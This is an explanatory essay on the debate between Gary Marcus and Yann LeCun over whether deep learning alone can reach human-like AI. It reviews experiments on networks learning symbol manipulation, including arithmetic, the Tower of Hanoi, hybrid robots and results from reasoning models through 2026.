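# Gary Marcus's 2022 forecast that deep learning alone will not reach human-like AI

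## What Marcus and LeCun claimed in 2022

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's best-known AI systems. It trains a neural network, a large mathematical function with many layers of simple units, by adjusting the network's numerical settings on large amounts of data until its outputs fit. In August 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in the magazine Noema that deep learning would not lead to human-like AI on its own. He was responding to an essay that the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun had published there in June. Their disagreement is part of a much older debate about whether a thinking machine needs explicit rules for handling symbols and, if so, where those rules come from.

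Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he discussed at length what the neural networks of the time failed to learn. He later founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. LeCun, who also teaches at New York University, was chief AI scientist at Meta in 2022. He is best known for convolutional networks, which transformed computer vision, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The two were once on good terms. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus recalls a civil public debate in 2017 and dates their falling-out to 2 January 2018, when he posted a long critique of deep learning and LeCun called it "mostly wrong".

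Algebra, logic and ordinary computer programs all manipulate symbols. Marcus had explained how this works in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the March 2022 Nautilus essay that provoked the Noema exchange. Symbol manipulation uses variables such as x and y, operations such as addition, and bindings, which temporarily give variables their values. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program binds y to 12, adds 2 and gets 14. It would do the same for a value of y that nobody had entered before. Rules are appealing because they apply to new cases, however little those cases resemble the old ones.

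A neural network instead learns from examples. After training on enough pictures of chairs, it places chair images close together in an internal space, and it classifies a new object by how near it falls to that cluster. This is a great advantage with categories like chairs, which nobody has managed to define by a rule, but less of one in arithmetic, where a close answer is still wrong. A hybrid system, also called neurosymbolic, uses both neural networks and symbol manipulation. Marcus's examples in Nautilus include AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, which combined neural networks with tree search, a 1950s technique for working through possible moves.

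### A hurdle or a wall

Browning and LeCun, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (16 June 2022), begin with obstacles that critics once thought fatal to neural networks. In the 1960s, networks could not handle non-linear functions. Backpropagation, a procedure for working out how much each setting contributed to an error, fixed that in the 1980s. Networks were then too hard to train, later lacked data and computing power, and after that needed too many hand-labelled examples. Researchers found a way past each problem. Browning and LeCun see symbolic reasoning as the next such obstacle and argue that Marcus is wrong to consider it insurmountable.

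Browning and LeCun acknowledge that the systems of 2022 had not mastered symbolic reasoning. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. This is a failure of compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole follows from its parts and their arrangement ("horse rides astronaut" is not "astronaut rides horse"). Browning and LeCun see such errors as signs of partial competence, because they think symbolic reasoning can come in degrees.

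Browning and LeCun accept that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. They dispute whether engineers must hard-code this ability or a network can learn it from examples. They connect this to a split in psychology. Nativists hold that people are born with much of their mental machinery, including a capacity for symbols. Empiricists regard symbols as a cultural invention that people learn through general learning abilities, and Browning and LeCun side with them. They argue that if the empiricists are right, a built-in symbolic module would be harmful, because it would force all reasoning through a bottleneck and cut off the odd, clever solutions that networks find for themselves. They add that researchers have worked on hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems since the 1980s without finding a complete solution, though they don't want to stop anyone from trying.

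Browning and LeCun conceded outright, though this is often overlooked, that nobody would build human-like intelligence just by scaling up with more data and bigger networks. They also said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, is not enough. They were optimistic about deep learning that incorporates new ideas.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus begins *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* by discussing the word "hybrid". Browning and LeCun seem to reject hybrids and then to accept symbol manipulation as long as the system learns it. Marcus thinks this confuses how a system comes about with how it works. A system that uses both neural networks and symbols is a hybrid whatever its history, so "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He also reads their acceptance of symbols as a retreat, because LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had ended a 2015 survey of deep learning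 in *Nature* by calling for operations on large vectors to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions.

Marcus agrees that a network could learn symbol manipulation ("Of course it could"), but says he considered that possibility in 2001 and judged it unlikely. He gives two arguments for that judgment.

One of Marcus's arguments concerns whether symbol manipulation can be learned. In *The Algebraic Mind* he had shown that certain three-layer networks, forerunners of today's deeper ones, failed to acquire various aspects of it. He concludes that there was no guarantee any system would learn it. He adds that something must be innate, since a system with no learning mechanism cannot learn. The argument is sound but limited, because the failure of one small design does not show that larger or different ones would fail, and no one on LeCun's side believes in a learner with no structure.

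The other argument for innate machinery draws on studies of babies and animals. Infants in Marcus's laboratory learned abstract patterns and applied them to examples they had not heard. Bees can work out the sun's direction under lighting conditions new to them. If creatures can do this before any schooling, part of the machinery is plausibly there from birth. Marcus complains, with some justification, that Browning and LeCun discussed maps, rituals and long adolescences but not this evidence. But the evidence concerns minds shaped by evolution, and it only weakly supports conclusions about what engineers must build into AI. Browning and LeCun themselves accept that success in AI would only partly vindicate either school of psychology.

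Marcus's best example is LeCun's own convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detector at every position in an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner applies everywhere else. The designer builds in this constraint, which makes learning far more efficient. He argues that a little built-in symbol manipulation could do the same for reasoning.

Marcus then sorts systems into three groups. Programming languages have the full apparatus of symbol manipulation built in. Other systems might start without it but have learning machinery strong enough to acquire it, given the right data and training. Systems in the third group cannot acquire all of it even with adequate training, and Marcus places the deep learning of 2022 in this group, with some caveats.

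Marcus supported that placement with a record of failures. Minerva, Google's mathematical language model and the newest system he could cite, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. It had scored 50% on a hard high school mathematics test, but Marcus did not count that as mastery of reasoning. Later models scored far higher. He attributed such errors to distribution shift, where a system faces kinds of cases that differ from those in its training. A system that has the rule for multiplication should be able to apply it to numbers it has not seen before. Marcus also rejected the argument that deep learning would overcome its remaining hurdles because it had overcome earlier ones, noting that start-up valuations had also kept rising until they stopped.

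### What exactly he forecast

Marcus gives no date, probability or benchmark for his forecast. Most of his sentences about failure are in the present tense, and the forward-looking part comes from his title and his statement that deep learning faces certain challenges "in principle". Browning and LeCun described him as saying that deep learning was incapable of further progress. Marcus rejects that reading and replies that deep learning on its own is the wrong tool for certain jobs, such as compositionality and reasoning. Better pictures or fluent chat would not be evidence against this narrower claim.

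There are really three claims in the essay, and evidence can hurt some of them much more than others.

The reliability claim is that deep learning on its own will stay unreliable at compositionality, reasoning and language understanding. Experiments can test this claim. Marcus blames the failures on the method's dependence on statistical correlation, so they should persist as networks grow and training improves. But he never says how reliable a system must be, and people also make mistakes in long multiplication. "On its own" is ambiguous too. A network that passes a sum to a calculator is plainly getting help from symbols, but one that writes out its working before answering arguably is not.

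The innateness claim is that either symbol manipulation must be built in, or something not yet discovered must be built in that makes it learnable. The second option is so broad that if a network did learn to multiply perfectly, whatever in its design made this possible could count as the undiscovered ingredient. Marcus comes close to saying so himself near the end, where he writes that whatever new ideas researchers add will "by definition" have to be part of the innate foundation that current systems lack. Read this way, the claim is consistent with both the success and the failure of any new architecture, so it does not forecast anything.

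Two parts of Marcus's claim can still be tested. The first is the stronger reading, that variables and operations themselves must be present from the start. Marcus leans toward this reading without committing himself, and a network that started without them but learned to use them would refute it. The second is his placement of 2022's networks in the last bin. If the same kind of network acquired reliable symbol manipulation through better data or training, with no change of design, it would have belonged in the middle bin, and Marcus would have been wrong.

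Marcus's remaining claim, the hybrid claim, is that progress toward human-like AI will come from combining neural networks with symbols. Whether it holds depends on how broadly "hybrid" is defined. Browning and LeCun use the word narrowly, for a network with a separate symbolic module that training cannot adjust in small steps. Under Marcus's definition, even a pure neural network that had taught itself algebra would be a learned hybrid. Such a network would refute his reliability claim but confirm his hybrid claim, which is a good reason to consider the two claims separately.

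Marcus made a much more exact prediction on 31 May 2022. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five set tasks in 2029. The tasks included following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify. The bet covers AI of any design, so even if Marcus lost, that would not show that deep learning alone had succeeded.

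### LeCun's answer

LeCun never replied to the Noema essay point by point. According to Marcus (2022) in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, LeCun only retweeted a short rejoinder from Browning, which Marcus dismissed as vague and empty. LeCun gave his views on the substance in a September 2022 interview, ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*. He listed adding symbolic reasoning on top of neural nets among the "misdirected" ideas about how to reach human-level AI. He said he did not know how to do that, and that his own proposal might achieve the same thing without explicit symbols.

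*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) had set out that proposal in June. LeCun illustrated the idea to ZDNET with the engineers who computed rocket trajectories at the start of the space age. They had a model that predicted the rocket's next state from its present state and a burst of thrust. They could try a sequence of commands on paper, measure how far the rocket would end up from the space station, change the commands to reduce that distance, and repeat. The distance is a cost, and planning means finding the commands that minimize it.

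LeCun wants a machine to do this with a learned model of the world. Write s[t] for the state of the world at step t and a[t] for an action. The world model predicts s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). A cost module gives each predicted state a number C(s[t]) for how undesirable it is, and the total cost of a plan is C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]). Every part is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in any action would raise or lower the total. It adjusts the actions to reduce the total until it stops falling, carries out the first action, observes the world again and replans. The network's settings stay fixed throughout, so this is inference rather than learning, and it uses no rules of the form "if A, then B". LeCun also counts it as reasoning, because many kinds of reasoning amount to finding values that satisfy a set of constraints.

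LeCun acknowledges that this approach is harder to apply to discrete choices. A driver can adjust a steering angle slightly, but at a fork must go left or right. For such choices he falls back on other search methods, including a form of tree search, while hoping that training will find representations that make the problem smoother. He leaves open whether the scheme can cover every kind of human reasoning. The fallback is awkward for him because Marcus considered AlphaGo a hybrid for combining tree search with a neural network. Marcus had also noticed that the design has six built-in modules and a hard-wired cost for things like pain and hunger, and he asked why LeCun would accept that much innate structure but not symbols. LeCun gave no principled answer in 2022. He had a position paper but no working system, and he told ZDNET that he could offer the basic principles of the rocket but not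 the details of how to build it.

The interview is better remembered for LeCun's insults. He said that Marcus was a psychologist and "not an AI person", had contributed nothing to AI and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on it. The last claim was false, and ZDNET added a correction listing five peer-reviewed articles that Marcus had supplied, some of them in AI journals. In a follow-up interview that October, *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022), the interviewer apologized to Marcus for not checking LeCun's claim.

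Marcus was angrier about credit. He set out seven pairs of quotations to show that LeCun was repeating, without attribution, things Marcus had said years before. In the closest pair, LeCun told ZDNET that the field had built a ladder, wanted to go to the moon and would not get there by ladder; Marcus had written in The New Yorker in 2012 that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". Other pairs match less closely, and one sets Marcus's words beside a headline that LeCun did not write. Marcus also cited another essay by Browning and LeCun, "AI And The Limits Of Language", in which they concluded that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Marcus had argued much the same in 2020 about large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. He wrote that having someone so eminent come round to his view was "a tremendous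 victory".

By September 2022, Marcus and LeCun agreed that scaling was not enough and that AI needed common sense and some internal model of the world. LeCun maintained that he had been calling the main training methods insufficient for seven or eight years, and he had not changed his view of the remedy. His agreement with Marcus lends some support to the view that the systems of 2022 lacked something, but not to the view that they lacked symbols.

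### Where the two stood in 2026

LeCun's opposition to language models hardened after that. In April 2024 he called them "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence, as The Next Web (2024) reported. In the autumn of 2025 he gave a timeline, which neither side had done in Noema. According to a Wall Street Journal profile that Climateer Invest (2025) reposted, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that world models would be the dominant AI architecture within three to five years (2028 to 2030), and that nobody in their right mind would then use language models of the current type.

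By January 2026 LeCun had left Meta. His new company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion to build such models, and in April, according to Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His reasons had changed little. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that a machine should solve new problems by searching for an answer in an abstract, continuous space instead of among words. He grants that some systems now generate many candidate chains of reasoning and have a second network pick the best, but he calls these "no longer pure LLMs". With that qualifier, he can maintain his claim even if such systems succeed, as Marcus can with "on its own".

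Marcus partly sided with LeCun, his old opponent, over LeCun's break with Meta. *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* welcomes the interest in world models but doubts that LeCun's new company will succeed. Marcus argues that a proper world model must hold explicit, structured knowledge about time, space, causes, people and objects, which a system can look up and reason over. In his view, LeCun is building one more opaque neural network. LeCun still held the view he had formed as a student in the 1980s, when he read a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget about how much of language is inborn. He told the Financial Times in January 2026, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, that Chomsky could not possibly be right because "we learn everything".

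## Controlled experiments on whether neural networks learn symbol manipulation

Small experiments give the most direct evidence on Marcus's claims about reliability and innateness, because an experimenter who trains a network from scratch knows what its designers built in and what it has seen, and can test it on cases unlike any in its training. In one of the largest, which Marcus cited, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks to find out which designs could apply a learned rule to inputs longer than those in training (*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, 2022).

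### Memory and longer inputs

The hierarchy, which Chomsky set out in 1956, ranks problems about strings of symbols by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. To tell whether a string of a's and b's has an even number of b's, a machine only has to remember "even" or "odd" and switch at every b, however long the string is. This is a regular problem, the lowest level. Reversing the string is harder because the machine must store every letter. It can do this with a stack, a pile in which only the top item is within reach, so the last letter in comes out first. A stack is not enough for writing the string out twice in its original order, because the letter needed first is at the bottom. For that, the machine needs a tape on which it can move back and forth. The top level allows an infinite tape and covers everything a computer can compute.

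Delétang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Their plain recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. Other versions had a stack or a tape attached, which the network had to learn to use. They also tested the Transformer, which takes in all positions at once and is the design behind today's language models. The percentages below are the shares of output symbols that each design's best run got right on the longer strings. Guessing would get about 50 percent right.

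| Task | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reverse a string | 62 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Duplicate a string | 50 | 53 | 100 | 53 |
| Add binary numbers | 50 | 53 | 100 | 54 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50 | 53 | 59 | 52 |

The Transformer had enough capacity to fit its training data, and more data did not help it with longer strings. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the codes marking each symbol's position, which take unfamiliar values beyond position 40. A built-in memory of the right kind did help, which fits Marcus's view, but the designers supplied only the memory, and the networks learned the procedure. On arithmetic with brackets, the network with a stack learned to store its intermediate result when a bracket opened and retrieve it when the bracket closed. The plain recurrent network learned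 the very simple even-or-odd rule without any added memory, and applied it to strings more than ten times longer than any it was trained on.

### Learning to multiply

None of the designs learned to multiply. Multiplication has since become the standard test case, partly because Marcus and others kept pointing to it (Minerva's trouble with four-digit numbers was one of his examples). Long multiplication breaks 4,321 × 8,765 into partial products:

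- 4,321 × 5 = 21,605
- 4,321 × 60 = 259,260
- 4,321 × 700 = 3,024,700
- 4,321 × 8,000 = 34,568,000

They add up to 37,873,565. The last digit is easy because it depends only on 1 × 5, but the thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen products. Four of them are in its own column: 4 × 5, 3 × 6, 2 × 7 and 1 × 8, which add up to 60. The hundreds column carries over 3, which makes 63, so we write 3 and carry 6. The 3 carried over depends on the other six products, which are further to the right.

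In general, let s[k] be the sum of the digit products in column k, counting from zero on the right, and let r[k−1] be the carry from the previous column. The running sum is t[k] = s[k] + r[k−1]. The digit to write is the remainder when t[k] is divided by 10, and the carry r[k] is the number of whole tens in t[k]. A model that computed t[k] would need nothing else from the columns to the right.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, correctly answered only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. It still failed on larger problems when trained on written-out working, and after a much longer training run that cost $50,000. On four-digit by two-digit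 problems, which were not in the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen before.

They also gave a mathematical argument that errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability 1 − ε, independently, it gets n steps right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 99% per step, it gets a hundred steps right only 37% of the time. This is a real problem for long calculations, but it applies to any person or machine that makes random errors and never checks for them.

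A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) reported far better results with a much smaller model in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. When trained to answer directly, it solved 29% of four-digit multiplication problems and 1% of five-digit ones. When trained to write out the partial products first, it solved 100% at every size they tried, up to nine digits by nine. They then retrained the model in stages, each time deleting a few more symbols from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The final model still solved 99% of nine-digit problems without a calculator or written steps.

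This result counts against Marcus's decision to put the networks of 2022 in his last bin, because an ordinary Transformer learned a good part of symbol manipulation once the training improved. But Deng and colleagues trained and tested the model on numbers of the same length, so it may have learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without learning a method that works for other lengths.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) worked out why direct training fails. They trained a two-layer Transformer on four-digit problems and tracked each digit of the answer. The network soon learned the last two digits and the first, and eventually a fourth, but never the middle four. Fewer than 1% of its answers were fully correct, and a twelve-layer version did no better. The same two-layer design reached 100% when trained with Deng's method. In that network, the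 first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions, and the second layer retrieved the ones it needed.

So the network's design could represent the solution, but ordinary training got stuck before finding it. Bai and colleagues then tried a smaller change, training the network to predict the running sum while it learned to write each digit. In the example, it would predict 63 as it writes the 3. With this hint, the network reached 99% without ever seeing written steps. The hint works only for multiplication, as they acknowledge, and it came from people who already knew the algorithm. Marcus could fairly say that they supplied the missing structure by hand, but they did so through training, and his innateness claim is about what must be present before training starts.

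Neural networks still struggle with numbers longer than those they were trained on. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, taught a small Transformer written procedures for all four operations of arithmetic, but its accuracy fell to zero on four-digit numbers, a length absent from its training. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, avoided this failure by building much more of the problem's structure into the system. Wei set out two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell starts with the product of one bit from each number. A network with 321 parameters updates every cell by the same rule, based on the cell and its immediate neighbours, then rounds the results to whole numbers and repeats. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it made no mistakes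 in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). Transformers given the same grid learned the single update perfectly but could not repeat it stably, and their accuracy fell to 0% on longer numbers.

Wei's network is probably the best experimental support for Marcus's argument from convolution, that a little built-in structure can let a network apply a rule to new cases. But its structure was designed around long multiplication, and it can do nothing else.

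Recent small language models still struggle with multiplication when they answer directly. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five of them on 16,991 problems, the largest with three digits by four. The best model got 60.8% right, and accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose. Wrong answers from one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. The model seems to estimate the size of the answer well and to capture some information about its digits, much as Marcus would expect from a system that learns by similarity.

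### Symbols inside the network

Accuracy scores can't show whether a network that gets the right answer has learned anything like a variable, so some researchers have examined what happens inside the network. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, picks up an abstract pattern from examples. They traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between positions. Heads in the early layers convert each word into an abstract variable based on its relation to the other words. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern over these variables. Later heads retrieve the word that the predicted variable stands for. This looks a lot like the binding of variables to values that Marcus described in Nautilus, and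 Meta's engineers did not program it.

Attention is well suited to comparing items, so a defender of Marcus might call it the innate ingredient. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this with networks they trained from scratch. Each problem shows one complete example of a pattern and the start of a second example. After "dog cup cup, pen hat" the correct next word is "hat", and after "dog cup dog, pen hat" it is "pen". Marcus had used the same two patterns, with nonsense syllables, in his experiments with infants.

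To see whether a network relied on an abstract code for the pattern, Li and Webb averaged its internal activity for each of the two patterns. They swapped one average for the other inside the network, without changing the words, and counted how often the output switched to the other pattern's answer. The output almost never switched with 200 training examples but always did with 100,000. A larger vocabulary and a greater number of different patterns had a similar effect. Variety in the data made shortcuts based on particular words useless, and the networks learned the pattern instead.

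Then Li and Webb removed attention. A plain network with four hidden layers passed the swapping test completely in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the Transformer. This result is awkward for Marcus because plain layered networks closely resemble the ones whose failures he reported in 2001. For this task at least, variables did not have to be present from the start. That leaves only the broader version of the innateness claim, which no experiment of this kind could refute.

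However, the patterns are tiny, and the plain network trained on five million problems, while infants learn from a few minutes of speech. Li and Webb's Transformers also reproduced only the first of the three mechanisms found in Llama and applied the rule differently. It is unknown how the plain network solves the problems.

Learned symbols may also be less exact than programmed ones. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports symbolic structure in a wide range of networks, which combine a code for each item with a code for its role. But the networks follow this structure only approximately. If that holds generally, both sides are partly right, because networks do learn symbols, but ones imprecise enough to allow the sort of errors Marcus complains about.

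### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple researchers made the best-known recent case against learned reasoning in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models, language models trained to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of disks: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and move the rest back on top. With n disks this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The puzzle is a good test of symbol manipulation because adding disks makes it harder without changing the rule.

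The models solved the Tower of Hanoi with few disks but failed at seven or eight. Eight disks take 255 moves, and the models typically made their first mistake around the fortieth. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help.

Critics objected that the models had to list every move and might have reached their output limit. Apple's researchers replied that the errors came long before any limit, and a retest supports this. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), researchers gave the Hanoi puzzle to several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and saw no answers cut short. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises a more damaging objection, that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were mathematically impossible, so failing them proves nothing. This flaw does not affect the Hanoi result.

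*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) based its objection on a preliminary test. It asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, did this with very high accuracy. They could evidently state the rule but couldn't carry it out by hand hundreds of times without a mistake. Errors compound, so a model that gets 99.7% of its moves right will finish the eight-disk puzzle less than half the time.

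Marcus's reliability claim covers carrying out a rule as well as stating it, so Apple's result counts in his favour. A model that writes the Hanoi program may have memorized it, since the program appears in many textbooks. When a computer then runs the program, ordinary software does the symbol manipulation, which makes the combination a hybrid by Marcus's definition. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), researchers trained networks to operate an external memory or a search tool. On one reasoning task, the networks went on to solve problems far larger than those in their training, which is consistent with DeepMind's tape experiment.

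### A hybrid robot against a neural one

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with a neural system on a version of the same puzzle, in which a simulated robot arm moves blocks between platforms. The neural system was π0, an open model that turns camera images and a verbal command into movements. The hybrid learned the rules of stacking from demonstrations, passed them to a conventional planning program, and used small neural networks to detect the blocks and move the arm. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the better of two versions of π0. Neither system had been trained on a complete puzzle with four blocks, where the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and π0 never did.

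The hybrid did this with 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, while π0 had 300 recordings, half of them complete solutions. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, the hybrid trained in 34 minutes and π0 in over a day and a half. The hybrid used about 1% as much energy as π0 in training and 5% as much in operation.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomed the result as support for Apple's, but the evidence is less clear than that. One of the two versions of π0 was given a correct plan, step by step, and still failed with four blocks. It had trouble moving the blocks, so better reasoning would not have helped. The task also suits a planner well, with few objects, fixed rules and a goal that is easy to write down, whereas π0 is meant to be a general-purpose model. *Neurosymbolic Embodied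 Agents* (2026) reports a somewhat wider test, in which language models in simulated households were restricted to actions that were possible at each moment. Fairly small models restricted in this way substantially outperformed larger ones that chose actions directly. These comparisons support the hybrid claim for tasks whose rules somebody can write down or extract.

### Frontier models without their tools

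Large commercial models show some of the same weaknesses when they have to give only the answer. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), researchers asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two numbers and write only the result. Most got a noticeable share wrong at 20 digits, and only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code stayed accurate as the numbers grew. Multiplication is harder. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit problems without written steps, but that even frontier models cannot solve five-digit problems.

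These multiplication figures measure what a model can do without writing anything down. People who need the product of two five-digit numbers normally let the model write out its working or run a program, and an experiment that forbids both cannot measure how reliable the model is with that help. Small networks are no better a guide to how frontier systems perform in practice. A two-layer Transformer that gets stuck on the middle digits shows what that design learns from that training, but frontier systems are far larger, are trained differently and can often run code.

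## What language and reasoning models have done since 2022

In 2022 Marcus cited Minerva's 50% on a hard high school mathematics test as a sign of how far deep learning still had to go. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% without tools on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong US high school students. In 2026, models settled research problems that had been open for decades. These results bear mainly on the reliability claim. They are poor evidence about innateness because AI companies publish so little about how they build their best models.

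### Training on checkable answers

Minerva learned mathematics by predicting the next word of mathematical text. This teaches a model to write text that resembles solutions, but a wrong solution can look a lot like a right one. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which had gone through a further stage of training with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem many times, writing out its steps each time. A program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't.

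One common version compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right. The average reward is 4/16 = 0.25, so each right attempt scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training adjusts the network to make the words of the right attempts more likely and the words of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those scores.

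Attempts in which the model happens to check a calculation or abandon a dead end succeed more often, so training strengthens those habits without anyone marking which steps were good. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve and whose answers a program can check. Mathematics and programming have many such problems. Later models also learned when and how to use outside software, as OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* describes.

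Weeks before the first reasoning model came out, Marcus restated his reliability claim in stronger terms. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) wrote that a language model is a bit like a multiplication table, good for the entries it contains and not much use beyond them. He thought the deepest problem might be that language models "literally can't sanity-check their own work", and his strong intuition was that they would never work reliably. He was wrong that they can't check their work. Reasoning models still produce text piece by piece, as earlier language models did, but they do check it, though they miss some errors.

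Browning and LeCun had not suggested this approach either, since they had said in 2022 that reinforcement learning would not be enough. The answer-checking program is ordinary symbolic software, as a defender of Marcus might note, but it only compares final answers and contains no rules of algebra for the network to copy.

### Two Olympiads

DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad with symbolic tools in 2024 and without them in 2025, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches. In the contest, high school students write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each.

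In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with a search through proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model that suggested ideas with a symbolic engine that worked out what followed from them. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a user named Justin Asher wrote that research groups used to translate many problems into Lean automatically and train systems on them with tree search, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero program had learned Go. By 2025, he wrote, groups were simply training language models to write Lean code.

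The systems that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used at the 2025 Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English.

| | DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Input | People translated the problems into formal language | Official wording | Official wording |
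| Time | Minutes to three days per problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | 4.5-hour limit |
| Graders | Two mathematicians | Three former medallists | The Olympiad's own graders |

Marcus had called the human translation of the 2024 problems "a kind of cheat", but the 2025 systems did not need it. They also had no proof checker to verify their steps, and OpenAI said its model used no tools. A system can therefore do gold-medal work without a symbolic prover during the exam, which is strong evidence against the view that language models can reason only when a symbolic system checks them.

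It is weaker evidence about symbols in general, because the problems were different and language models had improved. Symbols may also have played a part in training. DeepMind, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said it used reinforcement learning on "theorem-proving data" and provided access to a collection of high-quality solutions. Some of that data may have come from formal proofs. DeepMind also said that Gemini Deep Think explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before answering, which resembles a search, although no separate search program directs it.

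Neither of the 2025 systems solved the sixth problem. OpenAI's model gave no answer to it. In an interview with two members of the OpenAI team, Scientific American presented this as a major step toward fixing hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false information. A model that can detect when it has failed to solve a problem has some ability to judge its own work, which Marcus had said was missing. But one blank answer is weak evidence of that ability, and a formal system still has the advantage that any proof the checker accepts is correct.

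### Open problems in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions and are designed to be solvable in a few hours. In February 2026, experts gave AI a week to solve ten problems in a harder challenge called First Proof. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

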